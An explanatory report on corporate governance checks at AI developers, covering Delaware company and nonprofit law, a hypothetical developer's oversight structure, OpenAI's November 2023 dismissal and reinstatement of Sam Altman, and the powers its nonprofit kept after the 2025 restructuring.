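# Internal governance checks at AI developers and what replaces them when they weaken

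## Who can overrule the managers of an AI company

An internal governance check is a power within a company's legal structure to learn about, block or reverse what its managers do. Every company has some, such as the directors' power to dismiss a chief executive and the shareholders' power to vote out directors. Several developers of artificial intelligence have added unusual ones, reasoning that their products could harm people who own no shares in the company. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the directors. Other developers, such as Facebook's owner, Meta, have left control with a founder.

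Governments, courts, employees and the public can check a company's managers from outside its governance structure. These external checks matter most when an internal check fails or the people who hold it give it up.

We can compare these different powers by asking four questions about any decision, such as the release of a new model: who learns of it in time, who can stop it, who can replace the people who made it, and who can obtain a remedy afterwards, such as damages or a court order. Different people often hold these powers. For example, a shareholder with a majority of the votes can replace an entire board but might learn of a dangerous release only from the newspapers.

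### Shareholders, directors and managers

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have Delaware charters. A charter is the founding document a company files with the state, and bylaws are more detailed rules that rank below the charter.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. In practice the board chooses the chief executive, approves the broad strategy and leaves daily business, including most product decisions, to managers. Hiring and firing executives is the board's job, according to the State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess such a decision, even if it turns out badly, as long as the directors had no conflicting interest,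 informed themselves and acted in good faith. In 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, applied the rule to uphold a family company's dismissal of its chief executive, as Akin's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* (2026) reports.

A few directors can be enough to overrule a company's managers. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the board's seats makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides. If four members of a seven-seat board attend, three votes are enough.

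Shareholders elect the directors and vote on certain major transactions, such as mergers, but they do not run the company. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. If one class of shares elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Much of the discussion of the AI cases below depends on this last rule.

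Boards also depend on managers for information. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although according to the state's guide, directors should read such reports critically. A board that hears only from the chief executive may have the power to stop a release but not learn of any reason to do so.

### Why an ordinary board rarely blocks a product

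Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, and a charter can exempt directors from paying damages even for that. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and forbids them to make the company break the law for profit. No charter can waive liability for breaching the duty of loyalty.

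None of this obliges a board to protect the public from a lawful product. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors who let Meta harm society were also harming most of its shareholders, which are funds that own a slice of the whole economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. The judge accepted that this leaves a problem of externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on others without paying for them, such as factory pollution. The usual remedies are regulation or a tax, but founders can also write into the charter that directors should weigh wider interests.

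The ruling does not force a board to release a harmful product. According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), directors may choose to limit harm to outsiders, but nobody can compel them to. A board may also hold a product back because an accident would be expensive for the company itself. But an AI developer's own losses can be smaller than the harm to outsiders. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the developer receives the income from an early release.

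### The duty to monitor serious risks

Directors have a duty to monitor the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders enforce it by derivative suit, a lawsuit they bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the information it produces. In both cases the plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recalls that William Allen, the judge who wrote the *Caremark* opinion, considered this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

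Some claims against directors do go ahead. Listeria in products made by the ice-cream maker Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains.

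Two suits against Boeing's directors show when a court will let a claim of failed oversight proceed. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored a warning. The Delaware Court of Chancery let that suit proceed in 2021, JD Supra reports, and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The court dismissed the claims over that accident in August 2026. By then, safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, and a dedicated committee received regular reports. The plaintiffs cited ninety-five pages of these reports as warnings the board had ignored. The court considered them "yellow flags" about general risks, most of them accompanied by management's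 response, and declined to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

The ruling's distinction between legal risk and business risk may be the more important part for AI. Directors have no discretion to let the company knowingly break the law, but how much danger to accept in a lawful product is ordinarily a business judgment. The court cited an earlier opinion stating that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. So a board that receives reports on a hazardous model, discusses them and approves the release is probably safe from a *Caremark* claim, unless a statute forbade the release. Under current law, the duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to learn about risks but only a weak reason to stop anything. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the doctrine specifically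 to AI.

Shareholders also have difficulty finding out what the directors knew. Before suing, they must normally ask the board to sue, or show with specific facts that the directors could not consider the request impartially. At that stage, they have to work from company records obtained through a formal inspection demand, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

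### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit it intends to produce. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The provisions do not specify how much weight each should get, so a board may put safety first but does not have to.

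The test for directors is lenient. They satisfy the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the outcome and reach a decision that at least some person of ordinary, sound judgment could support. They owe no duty to the people affected, or to the intended beneficiaries, on account of those people's interests. If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance the competing interests, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so the usual charter immunity from damages still covers it.

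Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Listing would therefore greatly lower the threshold at the leading AI developers. At a company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need roughly $2 billion of stock before it lists and $2 million afterwards.

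The company must give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and factual results. The company does not have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly protects the board. It lets directors justify delaying a profitable model when investors object, but it gives people other than investors little power to challenge directors who rush a model out.

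### Control by a nonprofit, and who polices the nonprofit

A stronger arrangement puts a charity above the company. A charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, so if the charity appoints the company's board, people with no duty to investors choose the people who oversee the managers. The weak point is the company's own board, whose directors may not share that duty. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes a letter to two state attorneys general in which critics of OpenAI's 2025 plans objected that the directors of a public benefit corporation would no longer have to put the mission first. The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm had ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

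A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors neglect its purpose, and its beneficiaries can't fill that role when they are all of humanity, as in OpenAI's mission statement. The law therefore relies on a public official to oversee the directors. California Government Code section 12598 makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. (The section also uses "public benefit corporation" for a kind of nonprofit, which is unrelated to a Delaware PBC.) OpenAI's nonprofit is chartered in Delaware and based in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

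A few insiders can also sue. A director of a Californian charity may sue fellow directors for breach of its charitable trust. Guerrero (2023), writing for a unanimous state supreme court in *Turner v. Victoria*, held that a director who loses the board seat during the case may continue it. Otherwise a board could end such a suit by voting out the plaintiff. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI tested the harder question of whether a donor or co-founder has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

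The California Attorney General (2022) described a duty to supervise well over 100,000 organisations. In Delaware, intervention in a company's charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). The state hired an outside law firm and financial analysts for its talks with OpenAI. Frazier thinks states lack the capacity for this kind of oversight and proposes a federal charter for leading AI developers, with Congress or another single authority approving their structure. Yet the two states' attorneys general did get OpenAI to drop its plan to free the business from nonprofit control, which suggests that an attorney general who decides to act has real leverage, although the public cannot force one to act.

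### Special shares, reserve powers and committees

A Delaware charter can give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. Voting power need not be proportional to investment. Meta's insiders, for example, hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. Special share classes can also give voting rights to people with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors through its Class N stock, and Anthropic's trustees also hold a special class of stock.

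A reserve power is a decision that a parent body or special shareholder keeps for itself. The most common example is choosing directors. Another important one is approving charter changes, since whoever can amend the charter can abolish the other checks.

A board can also delegate nearly all of its management powers to a committee of directors, which is enough to let the committee halt a product. The committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute sends to a shareholder vote. If its mandate rests only on a board resolution, the board can shrink it with a later one. A mandate written into the charter or promised to an attorney general is much harder to undo.

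### What investors can do

An investor's formal power over an AI company often doesn't match the amount it invested. In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three partnerships. The published investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. According to press reports the staff cited, Amazon and Google held only non-voting shares.

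An investor without votes may still have a board seat or the right to name an observer, who attends meetings and reads the board's papers but does not vote. An observer can keep the investor informed without having a director's fiduciary duty. FTC staff also found weaker rights. In at least one partnership, the investor's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and in at least one, the investor received advance notice of important decisions. Investors varied widely in how much they used such rights.

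Financing agreements can add investor vetoes, typically over new share issues, a sale of the company or changes to the investor's own rights. Delaware law allows these vetoes to be broad. The founder of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had a contract requiring his prior approval for most company decisions. The Court of Chancery struck it down in 2024 because it took too much power from the board, and the legislature responded by amending the law to permit such contracts. Their terms must still be ones a charter could lawfully contain and must not break other mandatory rules, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed the 2024 ruling because the shareholder had sued too late. It did not decide whether the contract was proper (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses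 Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

The last power belongs to funders and is not written in any document. A developer that needs billions of dollars for its next round of computing depends on its funders, and a funder may also supply that computing. By threatening to withhold either the money or the computing, a funder can sway the board even if it has no vote. Funders can use this threat to press for caution or speed, but one waiting for a return will often prefer speed.

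### The four questions applied to one company

Tern Labs is a hypothetical AI developer, an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation worth $100 billion. A California charity, the Tern Foundation, holds a few special shares that elect four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elect the other three. A board committee can delay any release on safety grounds. A cloud supplier owns a tenth of the company in non-voting shares, has an observer on the board, and can veto any sale of the business. The chief executive wants to release a model that the company's testers consider dangerous.

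| | Learns in time? | Can stop the release? | Can replace whom? | Can obtain a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | If managers report to it | Yes, within its mandate | Nobody | No |
| Full board | If managers or the committee report | Yes | The chief executive | Can have the company sue |
| Tern Foundation | Only with a right to information | Not directly | Four directors | Not under the PBC statute |
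| Ordinary shareholders | Rarely | No | Three directors | Yes, with 2% of all shares |
| Cloud supplier | Yes, through its observer | Only by pressure | Nobody | Yes, it owns more than 2% |
| Attorney general | If somebody reports it | Through a court, to protect the charity's purpose | Charity directors, through a court | Yes, over the charity's purpose |

The foundation is the strongest body at Tern in one respect: it can remove four directors without giving a reason, and their successors could halt the release the same day. But it has to learn of the plan first, and company law doesn't require managers to tell it. It also can't sue over the PBC's balancing duty, because the 2% test counts shares rather than votes and the foundation has too few special shares. The cloud supplier easily passes that test and knows about the release, but it earns money when the model sells.

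A stock-market listing would change the fourth row most. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could then sue over the balance. They would still have to get past the board in a derivative suit, which may have become harder. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* that in June 2026 the court first applied a new, stronger presumption that listed companies' directors are independent, and dismissed the claims before it.

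## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. They had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but the episode shows that such authority can be insufficient when the staff and the main investor oppose its use.

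### A nonprofit in control and an investor without a vote

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond this cap was to go to the nonprofit, as Frazier explains.

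The caps were high. Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its first $1 billion investment, according to a filing by Elon Musk's lawyers that Heath (2026) quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The cap on the last investment started at $60 billion and rose by 20% a year, so it would have doubled within four years.

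Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but a GeekWire review of more than 200 court documents found that it could veto certain "Major Decisions". Changes to the for-profit company's structure, payouts to its partners, and any merger or dissolution needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. GeekWire doesn't mention a veto over the choice of chief executive. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and held licences to its technology.

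In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outside directors together had four votes, the minimum for a majority.

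### What the directors knew

Most of the evidence about the directors' motives comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so no court has decided whose account of the dismissal is right.

The outside directors had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

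The other directors also learned by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. Guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest in the fund, and he discovered Altman's ownership when he followed up. Until then, the other directors had believed Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI.

The directors also disagreed about who should sit on the board. According to Toner's deposition, some wanted to add an expert in AI safety, while Altman mostly proposed people from commercial startups, and the board deadlocked. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave because a Quora product used several companies' AI models. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Altman also considered personally donating several hundred thousand dollars to the election campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to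 rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected.

Sutskever prompted the dismissal. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He waited until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after a series of departures from the board. At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

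The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her information with several of the people it concerned. He could not say whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had gone through OpenAI's internal safety review, although the memo accused Altman of lying about that review. Looking back, he described secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

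McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three concerned the safety board that reviewed new products. Altman had allegedly told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, failed to tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that had bypassed it, and misreported legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo did not need its approval. The other three were the ChatGPT launch, Altman's delays over adding a safety expert to the board, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

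### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night.

On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, to tell them of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors told Altman at noon in California and announced the decision publicly. Their announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and several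 researchers followed.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to support Altman. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. According to Sutskever, the discussions ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger also needed Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft could probably have blocked it.

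On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a second statement, the directors said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella later testified that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that losing the staff to competitors would have been worse.

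On Monday and in the days that followed, more than 750 employees signed the staff letter, threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. They wrote that the board's actions had "jeopardized all of this work". Murati's signature came first, although she had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever signed too. He explained in his deposition that he thought OpenAI would otherwise "be destroyed".

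Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft's offer reduced the cost of leaving. In messages with Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The evidence does not show how much the signatories were moved by money, by loyalty to Altman or by anger at the board's methods.

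On Tuesday Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their views on candidates for a new board, and Nadella objected to two people with ties to Google and Amazon, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Altman then proposed D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered Summers too "mercurial", but Altman was willing to accept him. That night OpenAI announced a board of these three, with Altman as chief executive but not a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

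Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but they came from the company that supplied OpenAI's computing and had just offered to hire its staff. Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem.

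### The outside law firm's review

The journalist Ronan Farrow said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full review.

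According to the summary, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They found that it did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for hurrying, and for not giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. After the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

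The finding that safety was not the cause does not rule out concerns about safety oversight. Three of McCauley's six incidents were about whether Altman had been truthful about safety reviews. A director could object to false statements about a review without believing that any product was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board cannot accept such statements even if the model turns out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Directors who do not test models themselves have to rely on what executives tell them, so they cannot oversee safety if they do not trust the chief executive.

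The review may not have been fully independent. Altman had proposed the two directors who commissioned it, Summers and Taylor, and had discussed with Microsoft's executives what Summers might decide about his future. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial toward Altman, but Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either director's independence. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed each allegation. Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk, complained at the trial that OpenAI had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

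### Where the accounts still conflict

Microsoft's executives thought the cause was personal. Scott wrote in a 19 November email, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails (2026), that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss. Nadella testified that the directors never gave him clear reasons and that he suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Toner and McCauley describe much broader concerns, some of which, such as the startup fund, did not depend on Sutskever.

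Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she described her concerns as entirely about management, and she supported his return because the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Toner blamed Murati for not telling her own team that her complaints had influenced the directors. She said Murati waited to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that her own actions would shape them.

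Participants also disagree about the weekend. Sutskever recalled that the other directors, Toner most of all, were much more open to the Anthropic merger than he was. Toner publicly disputed this and denied arranging the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Altman has said that he first meant to accept his dismissal and that others persuaded him to fight it. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI #16* that reporting by Farrow and Andrew Marantz suggests otherwise. McCauley had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to warn of "an evil coup". When Altman texted Murati that the board had wanted him back "all weekend", she answered that the directors were convinced he had to go.

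### Too little support, or poor handling?

One of the two main explanations for the board's defeat is that it had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the support of the people who could leave or withhold resources. The directors appointed two interim chief executives and held out for four days, but they could not make employees stay, and Microsoft had offered those employees jobs.

In a meeting during the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a charity, which has no duty to keep a business alive for its investors. But if the directors had let the company collapse, Altman and much of the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had the computing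 power and licences to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit would then have lost control of the research without stopping it.

The other explanation is that the directors handled a lawful decision badly. This was a common opinion at the time, and MacLellan (2023) wrote in Fortune of a board "massively bungling a CEO's firing". Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors relied on allegations that Sutskever had not checked, gave their interim chief executive less than a day to prepare, and offered staff and investors one vague sentence of explanation.

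The four directors had a reason for secrecy. If any one of them had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo, and he and Sutskever had discussed asking Toner to leave. The directors might have lost their majority during a long investigation. But after the vote, they no longer had this reason to withhold examples from the staff.

The explanations differ on whether a better prepared board could have succeeded. If poor handling was the main problem, a board with the same powers and investor could have succeeded by having lawyers check the allegations beforehand, finding an interim chief executive willing to defend the decision, and explaining its reasons to staff and Microsoft on the first day. If the problem was a lack of support, such preparation might have won the directors more time or better terms, but Altman would still have returned. To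 keep him out, they would have needed another source of computing, money to retain researchers, and employees with less to lose from a cancelled share sale.

The fact that Sutskever and Murati signed the letter gives some support to the first explanation. They knew the allegations better than almost anyone else at OpenAI, so a fuller account from the board would have told them little. But Murati objected to the process, and Sutskever feared that colleagues who had heard almost no reasons for the dismissal would leave. If the board had given those colleagues a fuller account on Friday, fewer of them might have been ready to leave by Monday. Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances, especially if it had secured Murati's public support, but it would not have prevented Microsoft from offering the staff jobs.

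## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the powers its nonprofit kept

Thirteen months after the nonprofit's directors failed to remove Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can halt a release on safety grounds. But the foundation no longer manages the business, and its board can vote to give up the foundation's remaining control.

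### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

Until 2025 the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the for-profit company, so the nonprofit's directors could overrule executives on any business decision. The December 2024 plan would have turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation that controlled its own operations. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder, with its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

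Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the planned change, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to intervene. Its letters carry the names of a former OpenAI employee and of lawyers and advocates from groups such as Encode AI. The coalition's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that the charity's directors would breach their duty if they gave up control of how the company develops AGI.

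On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

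The coalition replied within days that "control" might mean little. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit would elect the company's board but not run the company, and that the directors would have only the usual duty to balance the mission against investors' returns. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also be limited, because they supervise only the charity's board and cannot make it use powers it does not have. The coalition therefore asked for a clause in the company's charter ranking the mission above everything else. The final agreements include such a clause, but only for safety and security.

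Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### What investors received

Investors gained the most from the end of the profit cap. OpenAI had argued in May that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were competing. All shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the closing, the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

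Microsoft may have been approaching its caps, which totaled at least $80 billion before annual increases. Microsoft (2025) valued its whole stake at about $135 billion.

The change also opened the way to a stock-market listing. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, but said it had not decided on timing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw few other places where OpenAI could find the enormous capital it needs.

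Investors did not get the right to choose directors. They can remove some, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These terms are in the company's charter, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) analysed after the closing.

### Microsoft's terms since April 2026

Microsoft's earlier contracts with OpenAI gave it no rights to AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). In theory, the nonprofit's board could therefore have withheld the most powerful systems from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The October 2025 agreement gave the decision to an independent expert panel and extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI.

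Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April 2026. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had by then said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI alongside a cloud deal, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but never challenged it in court. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need. OpenAI may also sell them through any other cloud.

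Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Reaching AGI would not end these payments.

Microsoft probably has less leverage over OpenAI's board than it had in November 2023. OpenAI can buy computing elsewhere, and Microsoft now has more to lose from a quarrel. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total. But Microsoft could still offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, as it did in 2023.

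### The California memorandum: directors and reserve powers

Under the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds its Class N stock. It also has "the power and authority" to remove them, but not "sole" power, because other shareholders can remove directors too. Some press coverage, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, mistakenly described both powers as exclusive.

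The shareholders' power of removal is hard to use in practice while the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares. If every share is voted and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total, which they cannot do without Microsoft. Even if they succeed, the Foundation picks the replacement.

The Foundation also has six reserve powers. While it holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

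1. amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
3. sell material assets or enter a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers a merger or a sale of the company;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B;
6. change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

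Most of these powers protect the Foundation's control from dilution. None gives it a say in the choice of chief executive, the budget or the company's lobbying. Unlike the old nonprofit, the Foundation cannot reverse a decision it dislikes on these matters, though it can replace the directors.

### The California memorandum: safety decisions

OpenAI Group's charter sets a separate rule for safety and security issues, on which directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance shareholders' interests against other interests. Directors can therefore vote to delay a model for safety reasons without showing that investors will eventually benefit, and they cannot cite revenue as a reason to release it.

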